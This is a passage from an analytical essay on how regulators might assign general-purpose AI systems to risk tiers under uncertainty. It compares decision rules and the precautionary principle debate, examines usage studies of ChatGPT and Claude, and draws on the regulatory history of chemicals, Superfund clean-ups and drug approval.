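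The value of each option in the residual state is unknown, so they set bounds on the difference between the options there. In the two-tier example, let m be the membership of the residual state, and let d be the number of units by which the higher tier would be better than the standard tier in a surprise. The regulator knows only that d lies between a low figure and a high one. If the two misuse models keep their weights of 0.9 and 0.1 as memberships, the standard tier leads by 14 units on the named states. Adding up then gives

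- higher tier if m × (lowest d) is at least 14
- standard tier if m × (highest d) is at most 14
- no verdict otherwise

Minimax regret compares the largest weighted shortfall of each tier:

- standard tier: the larger of 0.1 × 94 = 9.4 and m × (highest d)
- higher tier: the larger of 0.9 × 26 = 23.4 and −m × (lowest d)

The table shows the results for a residual membership of 0.1 and several invented bounds.

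| Bounds on d | Adding up | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|
| −50 to 100 | Standard | Standard, by 10 to 23.4 |
| −50 to 300 | No verdict | Higher, by 23.4 to 30 |
| −400 to 300 | No verdict | Standard, by 30 to 40 |
| 150 to 300 | Higher | Higher, by 23.4 to 30 |

When the values are added up, the higher tier comes out ahead only if it is certain to do better in a surprise, in this case by at least 140 units. Minimax regret requires only that the higher tier might do much better and couldn't do worse by an even larger amount. If it could do worse by as much as it could do better, the higher tier never comes out ahead under either rule.

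So the existence of unlisted uses doesn't favour the higher tier by itself. To favour it, the regulator must also assume that surprises would do more harm under the standard tier. In the earlier calculation, a weight of about 1.8% on an unlisted use was enough to change the tier. That result relied on a strong version of this assumption, in which the higher tier was exactly 770 units better if the surprise occurred.

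### Whether surprises favour the higher tier

Dominitz and Manski treat the precautionary principle as an assumption about the bounds and don't argue that it is generally true. They take their account of it from Grant and Quiggin, who argue for precaution on the condition that most surprises are unpleasant. That condition is plausible for projects that disturb fragile natural systems, which Grant and Quiggin mainly have in mind.

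But Grant and Quiggin also discuss scientific research, where people hope for surprises. A funder can choose between a development project with predictable returns and research that looks less valuable on every outcome the funder can list. They propose that the funder choose the research project that looks best, as long as its shortfall on the listed outcomes stays within a fixed budget. This works if unforeseen discoveries are worth more than the budget on average and tend to be larger in the projects that already look better. So being unable to list every outcome can be a reason to go ahead.

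A general-purpose model can turn out to have both good and harmful uses that nobody expected. One user may find that it detects a disease earlier than doctors do, and another that it can defeat a bank's identity checks. To choose a tier, the regulator needs to know how much difference the stricter duties would make in each case. The higher tier loses whatever benefit its duties delay or prevent, and it reduces harm from a new use only if those duties work against a harm that nobody had in mind when writing them.

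In the example, the higher tier cuts the loss from a listed misuse by four fifths. But checks designed for hiring and credit might do nothing about an unlisted misuse. The higher tier would then be no better than the lower one for any unlisted use and worse for beneficial ones, so the possibility of unlisted uses would be a reason against choosing it. Monitoring, incident reporting and the ability to withdraw a product don't require anyone to know the harm in advance. The EU's rules for models with systemic risk consist partly of such duties. A tier that consisted mainly of them would have a better claim to be the safe option.

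There are two reasons to think the bounds should favour precaution. Companies make money from good uses and have already searched hard for them, so a larger share of the harmful ones may remain undiscovered. Society can also usually adopt a good use later, but it can't reverse deaths from a harmful one. However, users find many good applications that the company missed, and people also die when an effective treatment is delayed by a year. Favouring precaution seems reasonable for very capable models, whose worst unexpected uses could do far more harm than a delay, and for duties that regulators can lift once a use proves safe, but it is hard to defend for every product with an open-ended purpose.

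### What the usage studies count

AI companies keep detailed records of how people use their products, and some publish summaries. OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT*, written with a Harvard economist, is one of the largest. According to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, the study covered 1.58 million messages randomly sampled from more than 1.1 million conversations between May 2024 and July 2025. The users were logged-in adults on consumer subscriptions.

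Nearly 80% of ChatGPT messages involved practical guidance, writing or finding information, and only 4.2% involved computer programming. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* adds that about one message in ten involved tutoring. Users asked for information or advice in 49% of messages, told the chatbot to perform a task in 40%, and expressed something without asking for either in 11%. Gizmodo reports that writing accounted for 40% of work-related messages in June 2025.

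Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a similar series called the Economic Index. For the March 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations from 5 to 12 February. The sample contained one million conversations, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. They came from the Claude.ai chatbot and the company's first-party API, which other businesses use to connect Claude directly to their own software. For the June edition, Anthropic (2026) sampled often enough to track hourly usage and added a classifier that labels what each conversation produced. In April, it also launched a survey that asks users how AI is changing their work.

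These studies show much more clearly how people ordinarily use AI, but they reveal little about the uses that the EU's AI Act lists as high-risk. OpenAI's topics don't record whom a message affects, so a manager's request to compare two job applicants may be counted under writing or the search for information. In the January edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) sorted conversations into personal, educational and work use, which puts a credit decision in the same group as a sales report.

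Usage categories can easily mislead about risk, as they do in education. A tenth of messages involve tutoring, but the Act's list of high-risk uses covers things such as deciding who gets a school place or evaluating what students have learned, and most pupils who ask for help with algebra are doing neither. A teacher who lets a chatbot mark exams may well be making high-risk use of it, but that message might not count as tutoring.

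At 2.5 billion messages a day, even a use that accounts for one message in ten thousand occurs 250,000 times daily. Rarer uses may not show up in a sample at all. If a perfect classifier found no example of some misuse among 1.58 million independently chosen messages, we could be 95% confident only that its true rate was below about 1.9 per million, which would still allow some 4,700 such messages a day. If the misuse could kill many people, finding none in a sample of this size is weak evidence of safety.

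### What the studies miss

Published usage figures are least complete where high-risk uses are most likely. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) excludes ChatGPT's business and education products and Codex, its coding agent, and says it therefore understates use at work and in education. A company that ranks many job applicants would probably connect a model to its own recruitment software rather than paste CVs into a consumer chatbot. Anthropic's figures include use of its own API but not use through other companies' cloud services. When someone downloads a model and runs it privately, the developer has no conversations to sample.

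Agents cause a different problem, because the number of messages or conversations is a poor measure of how much they do. One instruction to an agent can lead to hundreds of actions, such as reading files, sending emails and updating a database. Anthropic's June edition includes conversations with Cowork, its agent for office work, but a single conversation may cover one decision about an applicant or a thousand such decisions.

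The companies also classify their own data. For its January edition, Anthropic had Claude answer questions about anonymised transcripts, so any systematic mistake Claude makes about people's purposes enters the results. Even an accurate classifier can't detect a purpose that the user never mentions. Developers may also have reasons not to look too closely at actual uses. An outside auditor could check some of this by reclassifying a sample under categories that match the legal list.

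For hiring, credit and education, though, a regulator could more simply survey employers, banks and schools, which know whether they use a chatbot to make decisions about people. This would not require reading anybody's conversations, and the answers would cover downloaded models as well as hosted ones. A lack of published figures on these uses is a weak argument for a stricter default tier, because the regulator can name the uses and knows whom to ask.

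Past usage counts can be a poor guide to future use. Gizmodo reports that the work-related share of ChatGPT use fell from about 47% in June 2024 to 27% a year later. Even so, the number of work messages rose if total use grew by more than about 74% over that year, and the number matters more than the share for estimating harm. New features can also change how people use AI within months. OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* reports that multimedia use rose to 7.8% of messages after the company released a new image model in April 2026.

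### Unlisted uses and sudden increases

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that have already happened. They want teams to write scenarios, which would move events from the first group to the second. As a model, they cite a US government exercise that asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Two smaller hypothetical cases show what a list of such scenarios can and can't do.

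Suppose hobbyists start using AI to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs. The task would suit AI agents because they could automatically check the rebuilt code against the original game. Others might then use the same method to copy office software.

Few people would list this use among the risks of general-purpose AI, but it combines familiar abilities, and a usage study would record it as programming. A regulator that noticed it could extend its list by looking for other slow, laborious tasks whose results a computer can check.

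It is also hard to say whether such a surprise would be good or bad. Players might get improved versions of old games, while software companies might lose sales. The high-risk duties in the EU's AI Act would make little difference, since they apply to uses in areas such as jobs, credit and policing. Courts could apply copyright law to the copies even if nobody had predicted them.

AI-assisted cyberattacks are already a recognized risk. Carpenter and colleagues list cyber weapons among the dangers that the most advanced AI could bring within reach of malicious people. But regulators can foresee a misuse and still underestimate how quickly it will spread.

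Suppose a privacy regulator receives 200 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in a spring month and 1,600 in an autumn month. (These figures are invented.) The reports would give an early warning, but they wouldn't measure the growth of AI-assisted attacks unless someone established how many of the breaches involved AI.

An increase of that size would greatly affect the choice of tier. In the example, the higher tier becomes the better choice on average once p rises from 2% to 3.75%, even without any new use or any aversion to ambiguity. A regulator who had set the tier in spring on a sound estimate would have needed to revise it by autumn. A regular count of incidents and the power to change the tier quickly would have helped, but a complete list of uses would not have.

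The company usage studies would be unlikely to give such a warning, because attackers can run open models on their own computers. The privacy regulator in the example sees the rise because it counts reports from the organisations that were attacked.

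## Whether caution can count against every option

Strict duties can also do harm. A regulator that delays a general-purpose system to prevent misuse may delay a medical discovery or a defence against hackers. Sunstein (2005), in *Laws of Fear*, calls the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralysing for this reason. If an uncertain harm is enough to forbid an option, the principle can forbid strict regulation, light regulation and doing nothing, since each carries some uncertain harm.

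People use the word "paralysis" for several problems. A rule can forbid every option, leave unsettled which one to choose, or give different results when somebody redescribes the same facts.

### Harm on both sides

Sunstein's objection applies to strong versions of the precautionary principle. Clarke (2009), in *New Technologies, Common Sense and the Paradoxical Precautionary Principle*, contrasts these with weak versions such as the 1992 Rio Declaration, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for delaying cost-effective protection. That version is compatible with ordinary cost-benefit analysis. A strong version, from a 1994 conference on the seas, requires stopping an activity if its worst case is serious enough and there is even a small doubt about its safety. But putting a chatbot in the higher tier can also have a serious worst case, so the rule can forbid the precaution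 it requires.

A precaution can do harm in two ways. In Sunstein's version of the paradox, it blocks a benefit, as when long tests delay a new drug and people die whom the drug would have saved. In the philosopher Neil Manson's version, it causes harm directly. For example, deep cuts in carbon emissions might set off an economic depression and end in dictatorship.

John Weckert and Jim Moor reply that the duty not to cause harm is usually stronger than the duty to do good, so preventing a product's harm comes before securing its benefits. Clarke answers that this doesn't help when both options cause harm, and that a large benefit sometimes outweighs a small harm. Steel makes a more damaging objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. Regulating is an act of government, so the stronger duty covers the harm it causes, while protecting the public from a company's product falls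 under the weaker duty to do good. Weckert and Moor's argument therefore supports not regulating the product.

Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, argues that many people find the strong principle helpful, even if it forbids everything, because they overlook some of the relevant risks. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, and they measure losses from the present, so a new product's possible harm matters more to them than a benefit nobody has yet enjoyed. They also tend to think that nature is benign, focus on dangers that come easily to mind, and overlook the side effects of regulation. With AI, most people can picture a well-publicised misuse more easily than a patient diagnosed a year late because regulation delayed a diagnostic tool.

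### Peterson's theorems

Peterson (2006) makes a more formal argument in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*. He proves two theorems meant to show that no version of the principle satisfies certain reasonable requirements of rational choice. Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, proves both theorems from weaker assumptions.

The first theorem is about a rule that compares policies only by their total probability of catastrophe and treats two policies as equally acceptable if that probability is the same. Suppose policies A and B each carry a 2% chance of catastrophe. Under A, there is a 1.5% chance of a disaster that kills a thousand people and a 0.5% chance of one that kills a million. Under B, these chances are reversed. The rule allows either policy, but A is clearly better because the worse disaster is less likely. Stewart acknowledges that a defender of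 precaution can avoid this result by adding a way to break ties.

The second theorem uses a weaker rule. If two policies each have a non-negligible chance of an equally bad catastrophe, the rule excludes the policy whose catastrophe is sufficiently more likely. Peterson combines this rule with a requirement that better chances of good outcomes can sometimes make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Stewart shows that one pair of policies for which this is true is enough to produce a contradiction. This is unsurprising, because the rule never lets better chances of good outcomes make up for a sufficiently higher chance of catastrophe.

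Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, concludes that the principle conflicts with another view of rational choice but doesn't contradict itself. Someone who thinks no benefit could make up for mass death will reject Peterson's requirement. Boyer-Kassem also objects that the theorem needs a list of possible outcomes, while some advocates think the principle matters most when nobody has one, as with the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer, which nobody had foreseen. Stewart replies that the list can be rough and provisional, and doubts that the principle has any interesting use without one.

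The theorem doesn't show that maxmin is incoherent, because maxmin weighs harms against benefits within each prior. This is why maxmin leaves the narrow tool in the standard tier, even though a harmful use would do more damage in that tier. But the theorem does show that a regulator is incoherent if they say no benefit can justify a materially higher chance of catastrophe and then approve a product that materially raises that chance.

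### How Gardiner and Steel avoid the paradox

Gardiner's principle can't forbid every option, because it compares their worst outcomes and picks the least bad. Clarke considers it the most successful attempt to escape the paradox, but finds it too narrow, since it applies only when people care little about the gains they give up. Opponents of genetically modified crops, for example, often argue that the crops won't end hunger, or that other methods could, which suggests that they do care about ending hunger. Steel adds that several decision rules that usually conflict agree in Gardiner's easy cases, so those cases don't show which rule to follow in harder ones.

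Steel keeps the precautionary principle but tests each use of it. Any version of the principle specifies how serious a harm must be, how much evidence of it there must be, and what precaution follows. His consistency test requires that the version used to justify a precaution doesn't also recommend against that precaution. Among the precautions that pass, his efficiency test favors the less costly ones. Steel thinks a minimum standard of evidence isn't enough on its own, because the harm from a product and the harm from regulating it may both meet the standard.

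The example of the two tiers shows how the consistency test works. Suppose that a hazard, such as a new disease, will cause society a loss of 100 units unless the general-purpose system is available without delay, and that the higher tier delays it. (The figures added to the example in this section are also invented.) A version of the principle that forbids any option with a credible loss of at least 50 units fails the test because it rules out both tiers. Misuse could cause a loss of 1000 under the standard tier, and the delay would cause a loss of 100 under the higher tier. A version that forbids only options with a credible loss of at least 500 units passes, because it permits the higher tier, where the loss is at most 200 from misuse plus 100 from the hazard, or 300 in total.

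The threshold therefore determines the result. Under the efficiency test, a less burdensome precaution, such as a power to withdraw the system quickly, might then be preferable if it also kept the possible loss below 500 units without delaying release.

*Weighing the Risks of Climate Change* (Buchak 2019) proposes replacing the principle with a rule that gives extra weight to worse outcomes but still counts the costs of precautions. One version weights the better of two outcomes by the square of its probability and gives the worse outcome the remaining weight. With a 2% chance that a harmful use spreads, the good outcome's weight is 0.98², or about 0.96. The higher tier then has a value of 62.1, against 60.4 for the standard tier. If the higher tier also exposes society to the hazard, its value falls to −37.9 and the standard tier ranks first. This rule always ranks the options. But it gives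 the same result for the narrow tool, which also has a 2% chance of a harmful use spreading, so it supports caution about bad outcomes in general and gives no special reason to be cautious about unknown uses.

### How a hazard changes the maxmin choice

Maxmin also ranks any set of options, since it scores each one by its worst case. The hazard lowers the higher tier's value by 100 units under both models of misuse, so that tier's worst case falls from 39 to −61. This is below the standard tier's −55, so maxmin switches to the standard tier. The table shows this case and two others.

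| Case | Standard tier, limited misuse | Standard tier, wide misuse | Higher tier, limited misuse | Higher tier, wide misuse | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 95 | −55 | 69 | 39 | Higher |
| Hazard of 100 that only prompt release averts | 95 | −55 | −31 | −61 | Standard |
| Benefit of 130 if misuse is limited, counted as a gain | 225 | −55 | 69 | 39 | Higher |
| The same benefit, counted as a loss when blocked | 95 | −55 | −61 | 39 | Standard |

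With the hazard, the standard tier is better by 126 units under limited misuse and by 6 under wide misuse, so a regulator has no reason to choose the higher tier whichever model is right. A regulator who applied the precautionary principle with a threshold of 500 units would still choose it, so a precaution can pass Steel's consistency test and still be a mistake.

Maxmin is harder to defend when the hazard is slightly smaller. If the hazard causes a loss of 90 units, the higher tier's worst case is −51, so maxmin keeps the system in that tier even though the standard tier is 104 units better on average.

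### Whether a blocked benefit is a loss

Suppose there is no new hazard, but prompt release would bring a gain of 100 units, such as a treatment for an existing disease. If the gain comes under both models, the standard tier's worst case rises to 45, compared with 39 for the higher tier. The margin is 6 units, as it was with the hazard, so calling the benefit a gain makes no difference as long as the regulator counts it. But a regulator with the narrow view that Sunstein describes might count only losses relative to the present and leave out the treatment. Maxmin would then choose the higher tier, as in the original example.

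A benefit may also leave the choice unchanged even when the regulator counts it. In the third row of the table, the benefit comes only if misuse is limited, perhaps because hospitals wouldn't trust the system otherwise. This raises the standard tier's value in the good case, but its worst case is still −55, so a regulator using maxmin chooses the higher tier however large the benefit is.

The last row measures the same benefit from a different baseline, the point from which the regulator counts gains and losses. If misuse is limited, the regulator now regards the treatment as something society already has, so a tier that blocks it causes a loss of 130 units. This lowers the value of both tiers by 130 under limited misuse. The difference between the tiers stays the same under each model, but the maxmin choice switches to the standard tier.

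Mathematicians have studied decision rules through axioms since at least Milnor's *Games Against Nature* (1951). One axiom is that a choice shouldn't change if every option gets the same bonus or penalty in one state of the world. TU Delft's *Lecture Slides Chapter 10* (2010) calls this bonus invariance. Rules based on the worst case violate it, and so does Hurwicz's mixture of the worst and best cases. Expected value and minimax regret satisfy it, because their rankings depend only on the differences between options in each state. Both rules choose the standard tier in the last two rows, where it leads by 131 units on average and has the smaller maximum regret, 94 against 156.

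People can therefore change a maxmin verdict without learning anything new. A system's benefits look like gains when it first comes out, but a year later hospitals may depend on it, and removing them looks like a loss. Patients with an existing disease have reason to object if the regulator counts deaths from a new disease as losses but treats deaths from theirs as normal.

The way a regulator groups possible harms can also affect which option it chooses. Boyer-Kassem gives an example of a security service choosing between two ways to repair a leak at a nuclear plant. Suppose that one repair has a 20% chance of killing the team, all from a single scenario, and the other could kill it in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 8%. The rule in Peterson's second theorem compares only the most likely fatal scenario for each repair, so it picks the second, although that repair's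 total risk is about 40%. If the five scenarios are merged into one, the rule picks the first. If an AI regulator compared tiers by their most likely catastrophe, its choice could likewise depend on whether it listed fraud, hacking and sabotage separately or as one kind of misuse.

### Waiting for every prior to agree

A rule that selects an option only when every prior favours it may select none. Stewart notes that, under some theories, there is no definite preference between two options when one prior favours the first and another favours the second. This happened in the example when the weight on wide misuse ranged from 5% to 30%.

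If the law requires every prior to favour a change, a system stays in its starting tier while the regulator waits. The default rule determines whether that is the standard tier or the higher one, so whoever writes the default effectively decides the case. Agreement could also take years, since a single dissenting expert can prevent it.

Steel's interpretation of the precautionary principle is meant to keep caution from counting against every option. Its most basic part excludes decision rules that let scientific uncertainty block action against serious threats. But when delaying a system is itself a serious threat, the same reasoning counts against putting that system in the higher regulatory tier.

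### What a regulator needs to decide in advance

A regulator can avoid most of these problems by stating a baseline before it assesses a product and using it for both tiers under every model. If the baseline is the world before release, for example, a new treatment counts as a gain and a new epidemic as a loss. The choice of baseline can still affect a maxmin verdict, so the regulator should check whether another reasonable baseline would reverse it. If so, minimax regret or expected value is a better guide, since neither depends on the baseline.

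The regulator also needs to apply the same test of plausibility to harms and benefits. Suppose nobody knows whether the hazard of 100 units will occur, so its probability could be anything from 0 to 100%. Under maxmin, the regulator would treat the hazard as certain and choose the standard tier. A company could therefore escape the higher tier by describing an emergency that only its product could prevent. If evidence limited the probability to at most 90%, the higher tier's worst case would be −51 and the system would stay in that tier. The regulator should demand the same quality of evidence for the claim that p could be as high as 15.5%.

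Finally, the regulator needs a rule for when credible priors disagree. Stewart discusses a rule that first drops any option that isn't best under at least one prior, then applies maxmin to the rest. Suppose the last row of the table had a third option, releasing the system only to approved users, worth 0 under both models. Under maxmin alone, the regulator would pick it, because the tiers' worst cases are −55 and −61. But whatever the weight on wide misuse, one of the tiers is worth at least 1.4, so the third option is never best. Under Stewart's rule, the regulator would drop it and choose the standard tier.

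That result will look reckless to anyone who would give up 1.4 units to avoid a possible outcome of −55. Stewart notes the objection that a large improvement in safety may be worth some sacrifice. Paul Bartha and his co-authors reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value. Both approaches settle the disagreement without favouring a tier because it is already in place.

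## What too much and too little caution have cost in other fields

Regulators of chemicals and medicines have made decisions about poorly understood risks for decades, and their records give some idea of the harm done by too much and too little caution. A common complaint is that caution about obscure risks diverts money and attention from larger, better-known ones. Nichols and Zeckhauser made this complaint about US agencies that assess cancer risks in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986). The agencies looked for a "plausible upper bound" on each risk rather than a best estimate.

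### How cautious estimates multiply

To estimate the cancer risk from a chemical, an assessor multiplies several uncertain factors, such as how much a factory emits, how much of it people take in, and how likely each unit is to cause cancer. Cautious values for these factors multiply too, so the final estimate can be far too high even though each value may seem reasonable by itself. If an assessor sets each of five independent factors at twice its expected value, the result is 32 times the expected risk.

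Agencies often use a high percentile for each factor. A factor has only a 5% chance of exceeding its 95th percentile. Suppose the risk is the product of three independent factors with lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Suppose also that the three logarithms have the same standard deviation, s. Setting each factor at its 95th percentile puts its logarithm 1.645s above the average, so for the product

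- distance of the logarithm above its average: 3 × 1.645s = 4.935s
- standard deviation of the logarithm: √3 × s = 1.732s
- distance in standard deviations: 4.935 / 1.732 = 2.85

About 99.8% of a bell curve's area lies below that point, so the assessor has chosen roughly the 99.8th percentile of the risk, and the true risk has about one chance in 450 of being higher. *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks* (Viscusi, 2006) gives a much smaller chance, one in 8,000, by multiplying 5% × 5% × 5%. But that is the chance that all three factors exceed their chosen values. The risk can also exceed the estimate if one factor is extremely high and the others are moderate.

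If an assessor multiplies the 95th percentiles of three factors, and each is three times that factor's median, the result is 27 times the median risk. The risk's own 95th percentile is only 6.7 times the median. Bogen (1994) explains in *A Note on Compounded Conservatism* that the size of this effect depends on the number of factors, their relative uncertainty and the percentile chosen. If the logarithm of one factor varies ten times as much as that of each of the other two, the assessor's result is only at about the risk's 97.5th percentile.

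The same thing could happen with p in the tier example. An assessor might estimate p by multiplying the chance that somebody finds a harmful use, the chance that the safeguards fail and the chance that others copy the method. Doubling one of these would raise the average p from 2% to 4%, which is above the break-even probability of 3.75%. The regulator would then choose the higher tier while believing it was going by expected value.

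Nichols and Zeckhauser worry most that exaggerating risks distorts priorities, because assessors exaggerate most where they know least. If they exaggerated every risk equally, they would still rank the risks correctly. But suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, and assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who bans B may push people towards the more dangerous chemical.

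Something similar nearly happened with petrol. In 1985 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to cut the lead in petrol, which it thought might prevent 5,000 deaths a year among middle-aged men. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. The EPA had estimated the benzene risk by extrapolating from workers exposed to more than 1,000 times the usual concentration, but for lead it had counted only effects seen near current levels. The lead rule survived because even the inflated estimate for benzene emissions from service stations was under four cancer cases a year.

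This bias especially affects new products. Assessors can't easily predict how people will use a product that isn't yet on the market, so they have more room for pessimistic assumptions, and they often don't assess the older products it would replace. A general-purpose AI system is an extreme case. A regulator might compare the worst credible uses of a new chatbot with no misuse, even though people would otherwise have used a search engine or an older chatbot for the same purposes.

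Adam Finkel, a risk assessor, replied that cautious assumptions may offset errors in the other direction, such as ignoring how chemicals interact. Later, as director of health standards at the US workplace safety agency, he defended his profession against the charge of overcaution in Discover's *Who's Exaggerating?* Viscusi answers that nobody has shown the two kinds of error are similar in size. Even if they cancelled out on average, they would distort the ranking of risks unless they cancelled out for each chemical.

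### Hazardous-waste sites

The most detailed evidence of overcaution comes from Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. *The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) covers 150 sites where the EPA chose a clean-up method in 1991 or 1992. The EPA had calculated the risk to a person who might be exposed, without considering how many such people there were. Viscusi and Hamilton combined the EPA's chemical measurements with data on groundwater and local population to estimate how many cancers each site would cause over 30 years.

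The expected total was 731 cancers, 652 of them at a single site in Sunnyvale, California. The median clean-up would prevent 0.017 cancers, and the median cost per cancer prevented would be $384 million. That cost is based on the EPA's cautious assumptions about exposure. With average chemical concentrations, a ten-year delay before cancers appear and a discount rate of 3%, the median rises to $6.4 billion.

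A few clean-ups produced nearly all of the benefit. Cleaning up the 145 sites with some cancer risk cost $2.2 billion. Cleaning up only the larger sites where preventing a case cost less than $5 million would have cost about $72 million and prevented 704 of the 731 cancers. Sunnyvale accounts for 652 of those 704, but clean-ups at the other sites in this group would still have prevented 52 of the remaining 79 cancers.

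Cautious estimates helped spread the money so widely. At 67 sites with enough data, the average of the highest risks from swallowing contaminated soil or water was 20 times as large under the EPA's assumptions as under average ones. Under the EPA's assumptions, 94% of these sites fell in the range where the agency normally required a clean-up, compared with 54% under average assumptions.

*Are Risk Regulators Rational?* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1999), a later study of 130 cleanup sites, found that political factors and biased perceptions of risk largely determined how clean regulators tried to make a site. Regulators also gave risks to possible future residents the same weight as risks to current ones. A default rule for general-purpose AI could lead to the same mistake if regulators gave a chatbot's possible uses as much weight as its current ones.

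Other researchers read the record more favourably. Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund* reports on a study of 110 sites, which found that the EPA balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. Gupta, Van Houtven and Cropper found that it preferred permanent solutions, but not regardless of cost. At larger sites, it seemed willing to pay up to $40 million more to burn contaminated soil than to contain it. On this reading, Congress caused much of the excess by telling the agency to prefer permanent clean-ups.

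In Issues in Science and Technology's *The Superfund Debate*, Katherine Probst objects that counting cancer cases leaves out other harms, such as nervous system damage caused by lead from old mines, and gives little protection to small groups of people who face a high risk. She adds that land use changes, and that Superfund itself grew out of Love Canal, where people had built houses on a former industrial site. In 1995, however, the EPA stopped assuming that every site might become housing and began to plan for the likely future use.

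Viscusi and Hamilton's data partly address the first point. About 113,000 people near the sites were exposed to chemicals above the level considered safe for illnesses other than cancer, and clean-ups costing less than $100 million per cancer case prevented would have protected over 100,000 of them. But only four of the 21 clean-ups with environmental goals would have met that limit. An AI regulator could make a similar mistake if it judged a tier's benefits only by the prevented harms that are easiest to count.

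### Drug approval

When drug regulators judge a trial, they can err by approving a drug that doesn't work or rejecting one that does. The usual US standard allows an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated the threshold that would do patients the least expected harm for each of 25 leading causes of death.

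The harm done by rejecting an effective drug depends on the disease. One study scored each disease's severity from 0 to 1, using 2010 US figures on deaths and disability. It scored the side effects of treatment at 0.07 for every disease and assumed that a drug entering a trial had a 50% chance of working. For each disease, it then chose the number of trial patients and the approval threshold that minimised total expected harm, including harm to patients who wait while the trial continues.

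| Disease | Severity | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Ischaemic heart disease | 0.12 | 3.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.04 | 1.1% |

The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

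In the 2015 results, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lenient for five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Those five account for about three quarters of all the cases in the data, so the regulator looks mostly too lenient if we count patients instead of diseases.

The results depend on simple assumptions. If fewer than half of the drugs that reach a trial work, every threshold should be stricter. A real cancer drug may also have much worse side effects than the average treatment. But no plausible change in these assumptions would make one threshold right for every disease, since the best thresholds differ by a factor of about 25. A single tier for everything a chatbot can do has the same weakness.

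Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015) argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* that the US Food and Drug Administration worries too much about harm from drugs it approves and too little about harm from drugs it keeps off the market, partly because it wants to avoid blame. The victims of a bad drug can often be named, but few people know that a delayed drug would have saved them. An AI regulator would have the same incentive to avoid blame.

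### Late warnings and alleged false alarms

The European Environment Agency collected examples of too little caution in *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013). The first volume has 14 case studies, including asbestos, ozone-destroying chemicals and "mad cow" disease, and the second adds 20 more. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, a century before Britain banned the last common form. The first volume cites a Dutch estimate that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared the Netherlands about 34,000 victims and €19 billion in costs.

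The second volume includes leaded petrol, which some scientists opposed in the 1920s. Nichols and Zeckhauser used lead as an example of a risk that might have been neglected because of cautious estimates of another danger. For most of the century, though, the mistake with lead was to demand firm proof of harm before acting.

These histories show how harmful delay can be, but not how often early warnings are right. The agency mostly chose hazards whose harm later became clear, and almost any early warning looks wise in such a collection. To judge a cautious policy, a regulator also needs to know about cases where the predicted harm never appeared.

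For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Steffen Foss Hansen, Martin Krayer von Krauss and Joel Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had called a regulatory false alarm. They accepted only four as false alarms: the US vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976, restrictions on the sweetener saccharin, action against a disease of maize, and limits on irradiated food to protect consumers' health. In most of the other cases, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the matter, or no government had regulated.

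A review of 88 cases that critics of precaution had cited as false alarms confirmed only four, and concluded that fear of false alarms is not a reasonable argument against precaution. The review does discredit many of the critics' favourite anecdotes, but it can't support such a broad conclusion. The cases are the ones critics mentioned, not a sample of precautionary rules, so four out of 88 isn't an error rate. Unresolved cases may still prove to be false alarms, and a ban can stop the research and use that would have shown a product to be safe.

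The definition of a false alarm matters even more, because it excludes any rule aimed at a real hazard, however much the rule costs. Most Superfund clean-ups would not count as false alarms, because the chemicals were there and could cause cancer, even though preventing one case might cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Hansen and his co-authors ask whether the danger existed, while Viscusi and Hamilton ask whether the response was worth its cost, so both can be right about the same rule.

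The number of false alarms doesn't settle the question either. In the tier example, each correct decision to put a system in the higher tier saves 94 units and each mistaken one loses 26 units. A regulator that put every general-purpose system in that tier could therefore be wrong about 78 of every 100 and still do slightly better than one that chose the standard tier. With the original weights, it would be wrong about 90 of every 100 and do worse.

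### What the EU's high-risk duties may cost

Asbestos and drugs have decades of records, but the AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply until December 2027, so every figure for the cost of those duties is a forecast. The European Commission published its forecast with the original proposal in 2021. It expected the supplier of a typical high-risk system, worth about €170,000, to spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on having the system checked. The total is 5% to 9% of the system's price. A company using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight.

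A company without a quality management system, the internal procedures that the Act requires, would pay much more. In a study for the Commission, the Centre for European Policy Studies and two consultancies estimated that setting one up would cost €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it about €71,000 a year. A start-up with one product can't spread this cost over many products as a large software company can.

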